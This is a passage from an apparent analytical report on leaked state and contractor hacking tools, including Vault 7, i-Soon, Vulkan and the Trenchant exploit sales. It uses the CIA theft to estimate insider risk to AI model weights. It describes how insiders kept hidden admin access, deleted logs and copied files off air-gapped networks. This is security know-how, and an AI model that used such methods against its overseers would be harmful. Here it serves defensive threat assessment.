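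CIA staff also discussed what the Equation Group, the NSA-linked hackers whom Kaspersky exposed in 2015, had done wrong and how to avoid being exposed themselves. The CIA therefore learned to hide better by studying how another agency's tools were exposed. Foreign services can also read Kaspersky's analysis, and they now have the CIA's rules.

WikiLeaks drew a much bolder conclusion from UMBRAGE, a CIA library of techniques collected from other people's malware. It wrote that the CIA could use the library to leave behind the "fingerprints" of other groups, and it named Russia as one of the countries whose techniques the agency had stolen. The US government had blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic Party a few months earlier, and CNN repeated WikiLeaks' claim without caveats.

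The Intercept's *WikiLeaks Files Show the CIA Repurposing Hacking Code to Save Time* (2017) checked the claim against the files and found no plan to frame anybody. The developers wanted short pieces of code that they could combine quickly into small tools, because large tools were costly and revealed more if someone found them. They drew on widely available material, including Dark Comet, a remote-control program that anyone could once download, and RawDisk, a commercial product that deletes data. Investigators had found RawDisk in attacks that different governments attributed to North Korea and to Iran, so its presence in a tool would hardly have identified one culprit. Robert Graham of Errata Security told The Intercept that he thought Russian, Chinese and American hackers were all taking the same public snippets.

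Marble revived the false-flag theory three weeks later because its test files contained text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. Such text would be useful to someone planning a deception, but a programmer would also need it to check that the tool could scramble foreign alphabets, so the test files do not settle the matter. A false flag takes more than foreign words, and none of the published material describes a false-flag operation. The CIA may well be able to run one, but the evidence for that is general knowledge of how intelligence agencies behave, and UMBRAGE adds little to it.

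### The phone lists and the market behind them

The files included charts of exploits for iPhones and Android phones, with notes on where each came from. These charts are among the most informative pages in the leak because they show how the CIA obtained its exploits.

Motherboard's *Apple Says Many of the CIA's Alleged iPhone Hacks Have Already Been Patched* reported that the iPhone spreadsheet names 14 exploits. The NSA had bought one of them, a remote exploit called Earth/Eve, and shared it with the CIA. Britain's GCHQ also worked on Earth/Eve and had found another exploit, Nandao, which attacked the kernel. The FBI had contributed a flaw in iOS 7, and the CIA had found several exploits itself. Others were public discoveries by the Chinese hacking team Pangu and the independent researcher Stefan Esser. The Intercept (2017) described the same mix of purchases, downloads and loans from allied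 agencies across the phone charts, and WikiLeaks added that some exploits came from commercial contractors.

An attacker usually needs several of these exploits together. One gets code running in the phone's browser, another breaks out of the browser's restrictions, a third takes control of the kernel, and a fourth keeps the malware in place after a restart. Motherboard noted that surveillance companies had offered more than $1 million for a complete chain against newer iPhones. On RAND's scale, $1 million is the whole budget of an OC3 operation but only a tenth of an OC4 budget.

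Pooling exploits changes this calculation, because the CIA paid little or nothing for an exploit that the NSA had already bought, and it got GCHQ's discoveries without years of searching. A state without such partners would have to buy or find more for itself, so American files may overstate what a rival with an equal budget could collect. Sharing also meant that the CIA exposed work by the NSA, the FBI and GCHQ when it lost its spreadsheet.

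The lists were also the source of one of the leak's most quoted numbers, WikiLeaks' claim that the CIA had 24 "weaponized" Android "zero days" as of 2016. The Register (2017) found that several of the listed exploits worked only on specific Samsung handsets or on phones with a particular graphics chip, and that many of the attacks on the Chrome browser worked only against old versions. Most of the exploits raised the privileges of a malicious app already on the phone, so an operator first had to get the app there by other means. The figure is therefore roughly a count of list entries, some of them for flaws that Google had probably already fixed, and it is unknown how many were zero-days in 2016.

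The companies' replies are also easy to misread. Google's security director, Heather Adkins, said that updates already protected users from "many" of the alleged flaws, but Digital Trends ran the headline *Most Android exploits mentioned in the Wikileaks dump have been patched*. Apple also said it had fixed "many". The figure of nearly 80 per cent in its statement was the share of users who had the latest version of iOS, not the share of flaws fixed.

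Apple's claim is believable, because the newest version on the CIA's spreadsheet was iOS 9.2, from 2015, and Apple had reached 10.2.1 by the time of the leak. But outsiders can infer very little from it about what the CIA could do to an up-to-date iPhone in March 2017, because they could see the list only as it stood before the theft, and the agency had had more than a year to add to it.

### Signal, and cars

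WikiLeaks wrote that the CIA could "bypass" the encryption of the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp by hacking the phone and collecting messages before the app encrypted them. The most alarming early report was that the agency had defeated the encryption itself. The Benton Institute's news summary, *WikiLeaks Releases Trove of Alleged CIA Hacking Documents*, stated that intelligence services had managed to bypass encryption on Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram, and many readers took that to mean that the apps were broken.

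Fortune (2017) reported that Reuters found no evidence in the files that the CIA had broken the encryption of encrypted messaging apps. The methods in the files worked only after an attacker had gained full control of the phone, which gave him access to every app on it. If anything, the episode was evidence in favour of the apps, because an agency that could read encrypted messages in transit would have had much less need to collect phone exploits. But encryption protects data only until a machine decrypts them for use.

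WikiLeaks made a weaker claim about cars. It said that in October 2014 the CIA was looking at infecting the control systems of modern vehicles, which "would permit the CIA to engage in nearly undetectable assassinations", but it acknowledged that the purpose was not specified. It named no tool that could do this, so the entry is evidence only of interest and does not qualify even as "described".

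### The flaw Cisco found by reading

Some of the leaked material was neither old nor exaggerated. Cisco's engineers began reading the files as soon as WikiLeaks published them, although they had no code to examine. Ciccarone (2017), of Cisco's security team, reported that the CIA had malware for several families of the company's routers and switches, which connect machines within a network. Once installed, the malware could collect data, run commands without logging them, redirect web traffic and insert content into the web pages users saw. Its developers had worked hard to hide it and had tested it thoroughly, apparently to make sure it would not crash the device.

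The engineers then searched the parts of Cisco's own software that the files mentioned. On 17 March, ten days after the leak, the company announced that it had found a flaw. Cisco rated its severity at 9.8 out of 10 in an advisory reprinted in AusCERT's *Cisco IOS and IOS XE Software Cluster Management Protocol Remote Code Execution* (2017). An attacker who could reach a device over Telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, could take full control of it without a password. Many affected switches accepted Telnet connections by default. Bitdefender, an antivirus company, counted 318 affected models.

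Cisco had no patch at first and advised customers to switch Telnet off. About eight weeks later, the 11 May version of CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-006* (2017) listed a software update. Cisco knew of no malicious use in March 2017, but in April 2019 it added information on public exploitation to its own advisory.

This flaw was a zero-day until Cisco found it. It is the best evidence that the CIA's notes described real abilities, though Cisco did not establish that the CIA had used it against anyone. WikiLeaks had withheld the exploits, but the notes were enough to lead Cisco to the flaw, and other competent readers could have found it the same way. Patching could not have protected customers before 17 March, but turning off an outdated protocol would have.

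### How the files left the CIA

Schulte stole the files from DevLAN, a network meant only for staff of the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA's hacking unit. He had worked in the unit since 2012 and for a time administered one of its servers. In March 2016 managers moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator rights to restore his access to a project he had left. The CIA noticed, warned him and decided to take administrator rights away from all the developers.

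He had already secretly opened an administrator session on a server, and it stayed open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the archives. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the material to WikiLeaks from home using anonymity software, and by 5 May he had wiped his computer's hard drives.

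The task force reported in October 2017 that a CIA employee had stolen "at least 180 gigabytes to as much as 34 terabytes" in the spring of 2016. The upper figure is about 190 times the lower one. The range is so wide because DevLAN did not record what its users did, so the investigators had to make what they called educated assumptions. They listed the other weaknesses bluntly:

- Developers shared administrator passwords.
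- There were no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives.
- Users could reach old data indefinitely.
- The CIA had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another, so a person who could see one could see many.
- The unit had prepared no plan for limiting the damage if its tools became public.

The CIA thus had no effective control over USB sticks on its development network, DevLAN, although it supplied its officers with disguised USB sticks for copying other people's files. Yet DevLAN had passed its security certification and met every requirement the CIA then imposed. The task force blamed a culture that had put building weapons ahead of protecting them, and said the agency had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about staff.

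The report became public through Schulte's trial, where it was used as evidence. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department and released it in June 2020. In *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, his office argued that Congress had been wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from the security rules that bind the rest of the federal government, on the assumption that they would do better on their own.

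In March 2020 a jury convicted Schulte only of contempt of court and lying to investigators. In July 2022 a second jury convicted him on eight counts for the theft and the leak. A third convicted him in September 2023 of offences involving child sexual abuse images, which FBI agents had found on his computer. On 1 February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison for all these crimes. According to Newsday, Furman said "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage" but had no doubt that it was massive. Prosecutors put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars.

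WikiLeaks had predicted in 2017 that the CIA would have "little legal recourse" over its most valuable tools. It said the agency had left them unclassified because its officers could not legally put classified code on the internet, where implants have to operate. The prediction was wrong about the man who took the files, even if it held for people who later copied them from the website.

### The theft as a test of one insider

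The Vault 7 tools are evidence of what the CIA could do to others. The theft is evidence of a different kind, about how much one employee can carry out of a secret network. Its size matters because it overlaps with the size of an AI model's weights. Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released openly in 2024, has 405 billion weights in its largest version. At two bytes each they take up

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

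which lies between the CIA's lower and upper figures. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their newest models, but a model with two trillion weights stored in the same way would need 4 terabytes and would still fit within the range.

The lower figure would not be enough for either, because 180 gigabytes holds only 90 billion weights at two bytes each. A reader's comment under Schneier (2020), *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, quotes a writer for the blog emptywheel who said the trial evidence showed Schulte checking that about one terabyte had transferred properly. That would be more than the whole of Llama 3.1, but the account is second-hand. The task force's view that the Gold folder stayed behind points the other way, because he apparently could not take several terabytes from a better-protected place.

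Schulte was unusually well placed to steal from the CIA because he knew the servers, had held administrator rights, and faced a network with hardly any monitoring. An outsider, or an employee without those rights, would have found the theft much harder. But he had no government behind him. RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3, two classes below the most capable states, yet an OC3 attacker stole from one of the agencies that people use to define the top of the scale. A foreign service that recruited someone in his position could have provided training, equipment and an escape plan.

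The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, more than ten months after it happened. The task force wrote that if a hostile state had received the data instead and kept it secret, the agency might still not have known, and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the systems its operational units ran.

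## Leaks from hacking contractors since 2023

Since 2023, outsiders have also obtained internal files from several companies and hacking units that work, or appear to work, for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These are the states that American AI companies most often fear will steal from them.

| Leak | Published | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulkan files | March 2023 | Thousands of pages from a Russian defence contractor, dated 2016 to 2021 |
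| i-Soon files | February 2024 | More than 570 files, images and chat logs from a Chinese hacking company |
| "Kim" files | August 2025 | About nine gigabytes from one operator's workstation and server |
| APT35 files | October 2025 | Monthly reports, supervisors' reviews and malware source code from an Iranian unit |
| Knownsec files | Late October or early November 2025 | More than 12,000 files from a Chinese security company |

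### Vulkan's software for Russian customers

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an anonymous source approached the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung about NTC Vulkan, a Moscow defence contractor. *'Vulkan files' leak reveals Putin's global and domestic cyberwarfare tactics* (Dissent, 2023) quotes the Guardian's account that the source was angry about the war. The source said Russia's military and domestic intelligence services "hide behind" Vulkan. *Vulkan Files*, a page by paper trail media, one of the two outlets that led the investigation, connects the company with Sandworm and Cozy Bear, two hacking groups that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence.

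Five Western intelligence agencies and several security companies confirmed that the files were authentic, according to TechSpot's *Leaked 'Vulkan Files' reveal Russia's cyberwarfare operations*. LevelBlue's *Analyzing the NTC Vulkan Leak* reports that its researchers could neither confirm nor deny this, but believed the files were genuine because the details were consistent across documents.

SecurityWeek summarised an analysis of three Vulkan projects by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google:

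- Scan, dated 2018 to 2019, collects data about the internet on a large scale. According to TechSpot, it looks for vulnerabilities and stores them for later attacks.
- Amesit, dated 2016 to 2018, is for manipulating what people read online, partly through fake social media accounts. It also has functions related to attacks on industrial equipment.
- Krystal-2B, dated 2018 to 2020, simulates attacks of the kind Amesit supports, so that staff can practise them.

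The three projects are for preparation, propaganda and training, and none is an exploit. A database of vulnerable machines would save Russian operators time at the start of every operation, but a competent software company could build one without secret knowledge. Mandiant found no evidence of how or when the tools could be used, and LevelBlue wrote only about what they might allow "if fully developed", so they belong in the grade "described".

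### i-Soon's products, prices and complaints

On 16 February 2024 (18 February according to Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON*), someone posted the internal files of Shanghai Anxun Information Technology, a Chinese company known as i-Soon, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The leaker had prepared for at least a month, since the email address behind the account was created on 15 January, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*. Malwarebytes suspected a disgruntled employee in *A first analysis of the i-Soon data leak* (2024).

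A presentation by OSSIR (2024), a French association of security professionals, lists the leak's contents as product documentation, staff chats, pay scales, bids for public contracts and raw data taken from victims. The leak contained no source code. OSSIR also warned that someone could have tampered with the files and that the sales documents may have been untruthful to begin with.

Other evidence makes a forgery very unlikely. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and Chinese police were investigating how the files got out. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, linked the files to two hacking campaigns that researchers had documented in 2019 and 2022. Recorded Future tied i-Soon to three groups it was already tracking. Some of i-Soon's work is graded "used" because the leak contains stolen data, and part of it is graded "confirmed" because of the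 links to earlier campaigns.

The company sorted its products into three categories, and the largest, "Public Safety", contained 22. Prices depended on how long the customer wanted a product to last, how many copies he ordered and whether he bought a bundle. The range included remote-control software for computers and phones, tools for analysing stolen data, and a device for attacking Wi-Fi networks that looked like a portable battery. The New York Times found these prices in the files:

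- A local government in south-western China paid less than $15,000 for access to the private website of Vietnam's traffic police.
- Software for running disinformation campaigns and breaking into accounts on X cost $100,000.
- A collection of personal information about the people behind accounts on services such as Telegram and Facebook cost $278,000.

HarfangLab, a French security company, judged that i-Soon's influence tools were overblown and probably couldn't have had a noticeable effect on public debate. A high price in the catalogue therefore doesn't show that a product worked well.

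Malwarebytes names China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as a customer. The staff complained about their pay, and The Star's *Hackers for sale* (2024) reports that they also gossiped about the office. Bernsen (2024) argued in *Same Same, but Different* that such companies may resemble commercial spyware sellers like Israel's NSO and Italy's Hacking Team more than people had expected.

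In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of two officers of the Ministry of Public Security and eight i-Soon employees, including the chief executive, Wu Haibo. The indictment broadly supports what the leak showed. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon sometimes hacked on request, and sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the police and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. They also allege that it charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The defendants are out of reach of American courts, so no jury has tested these claims.

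At those prices, one inbox would cost a customer more than RAND allows for a whole OC2 operation, but far less than it allows for an OC3 operation. The methods were consistent with the prices. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the attackers in the 2019 campaign against Tibetan groups used phone exploits but no zero-days. i-Soon could evidently break into poorly defended ministries and unpatched phones across Asia. Little in its files would worry an organisation with a well-run security team, apart from the company's persistence and the number of its customers.

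### The 2025 leaks

Knownsec is a larger and better-known Chinese security company, but the evidence about it is weaker. *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak*, by the Israeli security company KELA, describes more than 12,000 leaked files and reports links between Knownsec and the Ministry of Public Security. Few people downloaded the files before they disappeared from GitHub, so DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) relies on images of 65 documents that one of those people reposted. Another company, Resecurity, published an analysis of the full set in December 2025.

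Risky Business' *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* reports an analyst company's finding that Knownsec mapped the internet infrastructure of 28 countries. The leaked files also allegedly mention 3 terabytes of call records from the South Korean phone company LG U-Plus, 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road-planning data and 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data. The newsletter attributes this collection to Knownsec finding badly secured servers while mapping and copying their contents. If so, the collection is not evidence that Knownsec can break into secured systems, because downloading from an open server requires no exploit.

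Two hackers using the names Saber and cyb0rg obtained the "Kim" files by breaking into another hacker's workstation and a rented server, from which they copied about nine gigabytes. They described the contents in *APT Down* (2025), an article in the long-running hacker magazine Phrack. Intel 471 (2025) reports that the magazine handed out printed copies at the DEF CON conference on 8 August, and that Saber and cyb0rg thought their target belonged to Kimsuky, a North Korean group.

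The files appear to record real attacks, but their attribution is disputed. *Larva-25010*, by the South Korean security company AhnLab, cites an earlier post that found a high possibility that the attacker was Chinese and did not speak Korean. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) still attributes the attacks to North Korea but also reports Chinese-language tools and infrastructure. The operator mostly stole passwords from targets in South Korea and Taiwan, using fake login pages and software that extracts text from images. He also had a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder inside the operating system, which takes more skill than phishing.

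Saber and cyb0rg headed one section of their article "Dear Kimsuky, you are no hacker". War on the Rocks, a national security publication, noted that they had warned the victims in advance and that their article was closer to an intelligence assessment than a hacker's diary. It suggested that a government may have been behind the release, and that the mockery could help shape how people see North Korea's abilities. That is speculation, but it is a reason to judge the operator by his tools rather than by the article's commentary.

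The Iranian files concern APT35, also called Charming Kitten, a group that researchers attribute to the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence organisation. They appeared on GitHub in October 2025. DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025) describes a unit inside a military bureaucracy, where members reported their hours, completed tasks and phishing success rates every month and supervisors signed the reviews. Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed* reports that the unit could also break into systems and extract data from targets' devices, though outsiders had believed it only did phishing.

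This leak is the best authenticated of the three from 2025. CloudSEK, a security company, matched source code in the files to BellaCiao, malware that Bitdefender had analysed independently in 2023, so that tool's grade is "confirmed". CloudSEK also matched Bitcoin payments to the public transaction record and confirmed that leaked server passwords still worked, but cautioned that it could not verify everything in the files.

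### Two explanations for mid-level work

None of the five leaks contains anything comparable to the NSA's firmware implants or its Windows toolkit. Most of the work looks like OC3 on RAND's scale, but done in larger volume and with a government's protection. These states may be weaker than the NSA was in 2013, or their agencies may give contractors the routine work and keep the difficult work for themselves, so that their best tools don't appear in these leaks.

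For Russia the second explanation is clearly better. The US government has blamed Sandworm, a Vulkan customer, for two blackouts in Ukraine, and nothing in Vulkan's files would have been enough to cause one. So at least one of Vulkan's customers could do much more than the files suggest. Mandiant thought it feasible that Vulkan's projects were only part of what Russian state hackers were pursuing. The state also trains its own people. DomainTools' *University Leak Exposes Russia's Military Cyber Training Pipeline* describes files from Bauman University in Moscow about a department that taught subjects including malware analysis and placed students in military units. The files don't give every graduate's final posting.

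The contractor leaks seem to understate the skill of China's best attackers too. In early 2021, a group that Microsoft attributed to the Chinese state used four zero-days together to break into Exchange mail servers, a much harder operation than anything in i-Soon's files. Some Chinese groups also had NSA exploits before the Shadow Brokers published them.

The first explanation is more plausible for Iran, because the files come from inside a Revolutionary Guards unit. Its managers counted phishing successes, which suggests that phishing was a large part of the work. Iran may have a better unit elsewhere, but this leak contains no evidence of one. The "Kim" files can't show which explanation is right for North Korea while analysts disagree about the operator's nationality.

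Leaks are also a poor way to find a country's best hackers. Badly paid, angry employees appear to have leaked i-Soon's files, and how Knownsec's files reached GitHub is unknown. A small company that sells a few expensive exploits to one ministry has less reason to keep thousands of sales documents and can afford to pay its staff well. If China has such companies, they are less likely to turn up in a leak than i-Soon was.

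### China's rule on reporting flaws

The Chinese state can obtain vulnerabilities without buying them from a contractor. Since 1 September 2021, regulations have required companies that make network products in China to report any vulnerability they learn of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The regulations also forbid people to pass details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

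Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, that the ministry shares its database of reported flaws with China's national computer emergency team. That team passes reports on to partners, which include an arm of the Ministry of State Security. An intelligence officer could therefore learn of a flaw while it is still a zero-day. If the maker reports a flaw on the second day and takes 90 days to produce a patch, the deadline that Google's researchers usually give, officials could know about the flaw for up to 88 days before the patch is released.

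The evidence that hackers have used flaws from this system is suggestive but indirect. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft wrote that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days over the previous year "likely reflects" the first full year of the reporting rule. Microsoft did not trace any particular flaw from a report under the rule to an attack, and the groups could have used more zero-days for other reasons, such as having more money.

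A case from before the rule is better evidence that the state uses researchers' discoveries. In November 2018 a researcher from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 won $200,000 at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, for an exploit that took control of an iPhone. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that American officials had concluded that Chinese intelligence used the same exploit against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, before Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. The contest was not part of the reporting system, but the case shows that an exploit demonstrated in public could be used in an attack within months.

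The rule gives the state a supply of newly reported flaws that doesn't depend on its contractors' talent, though somebody still has to turn each flaw into a working exploit. Estimates based on i-Soon's price list leave out this supply, which may be important.

### The theft from Trenchant

The United States also relies on contractors, and they sometimes do hold the best tools. Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, sells zero-day exploits and other hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. In 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, admitted selling eight of its exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Operation Zero claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence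 agency before joining one of the companies that became Trenchant.

Williams sold his first exploit in April 2022 under the name John Taylor, for about $240,000. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes contracts that read like ordinary software sales. The broker paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and more if the code kept working. One contract, from December 2023, was worth $2 million, and another included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The broker promised more than $4 million in total, and Williams received at least $1.3 million.

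Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network. Williams copied the files to a portable hard drive at its offices in Washington and Sydney, moved them to his own computer, and removed anything that identified him or the company. This set off no security alerts. In October 2024, about two and a half years after the first sale, the company learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. It then had Williams oversee the person who ran the internal inquiry. In June 2025 he signed a contract to sell another exploit for $500,000, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft.

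The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced in February 2026. He admitted that the theft had cost his employer $35 million. In his FBI interview, he had estimated that at least two of the tools accounted for that loss, though Zero Day notes that the basis for the figure is unclear. If the estimate was roughly right, he agreed to sell all eight tools for about a ninth of the loss from two of them.

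The public record does not identify the products the exploits worked against, so it reveals little about what Trenchant's tools could do. A US attorney said they would have let Russia into "millions of digital devices", a claim that is hard for outsiders to check. The price is more informative. The promised $4 million is less than half the budget RAND assigns to an OC4 operation, and for that money a Russian broker obtained several current tools that a leading Western supplier had built for intelligence agencies.

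The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner on the day of the sentencing. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company was also interested in data that people upload to AI applications. Obtaining that data would expose users' secrets, but it is different from stealing a model's weights.

### Where the exploits went

The Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it did not name. Williams noticed during the sales that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he continued selling.

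A second trail became public in March 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits in five complete chains, which worked on versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google's researchers saw three users of it in 2025:

1. In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets.
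2. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked chosen visitors.
3. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites, where it attacked any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone and stole cryptocurrency.

The kit went from targeted spying to mass theft in less than a year. By then it contained no known zero-days, because in January 2024 Apple had fixed the newest flaw that Google identified in its first capture of the kit. It still worked on phones whose owners had not updated them.

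Kaspersky's *Coruna* reported that one of the kit's exploits is an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation, a campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023 after it infected iPhones on the company's own network. The kit's five iPhone kernel exploits share the same underlying code, and two of them date from after that discovery. Kaspersky concluded that a single developer or team had designed the kit as a whole and continued to improve it after its exposure. Somebody had therefore maintained this code for years, much as the NSA had maintained its Windows tools.

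Nobody has publicly proved who that was. Slashdot's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit* repeats a WIRED report that the kit possibly came from a contractor to the US government. The developers wrote their comments in native English, which fits that theory but would also fit companies in several other countries. Neither Google nor Kaspersky connects the kit with Williams. The timing and his Russian buyer would fit such a connection, but a Russian group could also have bought the kit from another broker or captured it from an attack, as Symantec thought Buckeye had done with the NSA's code. Google says only that the kit's spread suggests an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits.

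## What the leaks have in common and where they differ

The table compares the leaks as whole collections. The four that appeared on GitHub or in Phrack in 2024 and 2025 share a row because they are similar in most of the respects compared.

| Leak | Date of the material | Delay before publication | Documents or code | Access the tools assume | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANT catalogue | 2008–2009 | About 5 years | Documents | Control of the machine already, an intercepted parcel, or a person nearby | Mostly described; rewriting hard-drive firmware confirmed |
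| NSA files on interdiction and large-scale hacking | Mostly 2009–2013 | About 1 to 5 years | Documents | Control of a delivery route, or sensors on major internet routes | Used |
| Shadow Brokers | Newest about 2013 | 3 to 4 years | Working code and operators' notes | A network connection to the target, sometimes also a password | Used; several tools confirmed |
| Vault 7 | 2013–2016, with some notes back to 2011 | About 1 year for the newest | Documents, some source code | Often a person at or near the device | Mostly described; a few tools confirmed |
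| Vulkan files | 2016–2021 | About 2 to 7 years | Documents | No break-in tools | Described |
| i-Soon, "Kim", APT35 and Knownsec files | Mixed | Mixed | Documents, chats, stolen data, some malware code | Stolen passwords, unpatched devices, open servers | Described to confirmed |

The delay before publication makes the tools look more outdated than they were at the time of the theft. The newest CIA files were at most a few months old when Schulte copied them, and the NSA's Windows tools still included five zero-days when somebody took them.

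Much of the difference in access comes from which office lost the files. ANT supplied implants to colleagues who had often broken in already, so nearly everything in its catalogue is for staying in. The Shadow Brokers' files look like an operator's working copy, and an operator needs exploits to get in. Vault 7 came from developers' notes, and the i-Soon leak included price lists and staff complaints. The CIA tools that outsiders have found in the field worked remotely, although the table might suggest that the NSA hacked from a distance and the CIA sent people.

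The strength of the evidence depends mostly on whether outsiders have code to compare. A slide may describe an ability accurately but give them nothing to test. Code contains version numbers, encryption keys, build dates and careless file names, which antivirus companies can check against their large collections of old samples. Four teams have matched malware found in the field with leaked American files, but the quality of the matches varies widely.

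### The Equation Group's hard-drive modules

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes malware that the company's researchers found by chance while studying a different spying tool. The malware was on a computer in the Middle East that at least five other hacking groups had also infected. By comparing code and network traffic, the researchers traced a family of programs back to 2001 and perhaps to 1996.

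The most striking finds were two modules for rewriting hard-drive firmware, with build dates of 2010 and 2013. The older one worked on drives from the same four manufacturers that ANT had listed for IRATEMONK a couple of years earlier. The newer one also worked on Toshiba and Hitachi drives and several makes of solid-state drive, so somebody had kept updating the tool as the market changed. Both could also reserve hidden storage on the drive.

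IRATEMONK and the malware that Kaspersky found are a good match, because they share the same four manufacturers, the same unusual technique and roughly the same years. The match falls short of proof because IRATEMONK is not among the code names that Kaspersky found in the malware. One of those names, GROK, does appear in NSA documents that Der Spiegel had published, where it refers to a program that records keystrokes, and Kaspersky's GROK also records keystrokes. The initials "UR" would also fit UNITEDRAKE, an implant that ANT named as an installer for IRATEMONK, but two letters are weak evidence. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, noted that Reuters soon quoted an anonymous former NSA employee who said the agency had developed the malware.

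Kaspersky's researchers found only a few victims of the firmware modules and concluded that the attackers probably kept them for the most valuable targets or for very unusual circumstances. ANT had marked IRATEMONK as "deployed", which was apparently true, but the catalogue's status lines did not show how rarely a tool was used.

The researchers also found outside evidence of interdiction. Some participants in a scientific conference in Houston were posted a CD of the proceedings after they returned home. Along with the slideshow, the disc held an installer for DoubleFantasy, an implant that checks whether a machine belongs to the intended target before operators send anything more valuable. Kaspersky did not believe the organisers had done this deliberately and could not establish how the attackers had gained access to the discs. Interdiction of posted discs therefore counts as "confirmed",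 while interdiction of routers and servers stays at "used".

The report also offers a rough check on the scale of NSA hacking. Three strings left in the malware in 2008 contain what look like serial numbers, from which Kaspersky estimated about 2,000 new infections a month. According to the leaked budget figures, the number of machines with NSA implants rose from 21,252 in 2008 to 68,975 in 2011, a net gain of

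(68,975 − 21,252) / 36 ≈ 1,300 a month

One figure counts new infections and the other counts growth after subtracting lost infections, and the NSA may have had implants that Kaspersky never saw. Still, the figures are close enough that neither looks wildly exaggerated. Kaspersky had directly counted just over 500 victims, less than one per cent of the NSA's 2011 total.

The Equation Group once captured the Internet Explorer exploit from the 2009 Aurora attacks on Google and other American companies, and used it against government users in Afghanistan. Chinese groups later did much the same with the NSA's tools.

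### Longhorn and the CIA's changelog

Vault 7 included a changelog for a program called Fluxwire, listing each version and its date. Symantec's *Longhorn* compares the changelog with malware samples the company had collected from a hacking group it named Longhorn and had followed since 2014.

| Fluxwire version | Date in the CIA's changelog | Build date of Symantec's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0.0 | 23 August 2013 | 23 August 2013 |
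| 3.1.0 | 20 February 2014 | 21 February 2014 |
| 3.1.1 | 14 May 2014 | 15 May 2014 |
| 3.2.1 | 18 August 2014 | 3 September 2014 |
| 3.3.0 | 25 February 2015 | 25 February 2015 |

The first four samples contain the same version numbers as the changelog. The fifth contains none, but it was built with a new compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, and the CIA's developers recorded switching to that compiler on the day the sample was built. Symantec also matched a leaked specification for a tool called Archangel to a second Longhorn program, and found that all of the group's tools followed the CIA's encryption rules.

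I can't think of a plausible innocent explanation for those dates. They also suggest that CIA developers did not always follow the agency's rule to remove build dates from their programs, since the dates were still there in at least these five cases.

Symantec did not name the CIA, as SC Media's *Symantec links Vault 7 actor to in-the-wild attacks from 'Longhorn' threat group* pointed out, but it reported signs that the malware's author was an English-speaking North American. The malware used the letters MTWRFSU for the days of the week, an abbreviation common in North American academic calendars, and one of its code words was SCOOBYSNACK. Schulte's conviction has since settled that the Vault 7 files came from the CIA.

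Longhorn had attacked 40 targets in at least 16 countries. It once infected a computer in the United States, but somebody ran an uninstaller within hours, and Symantec thought the infection might have been a mistake. The group reached at least one target with a zero-day hidden in a Word document, and it configured its malware for each network before entering it.

This evidence raises the grade of Fluxwire and Archangel, which hardly anyone had written about. Weeping Angel, Brutal Kangaroo and the decoy programs on USB sticks are still graded only "described".

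### Bvp47 and the private key

The technically strongest of the four matches is also the worst presented. Pangu Lab's *Bvp47 Top-tier Backdoor of US NSA Equation Group* (2022) describes a Linux back door that the Chinese security firm extracted in 2013 from a computer in what it calls "a key domestic department". The researchers could run the program but could not make it carry out commands.

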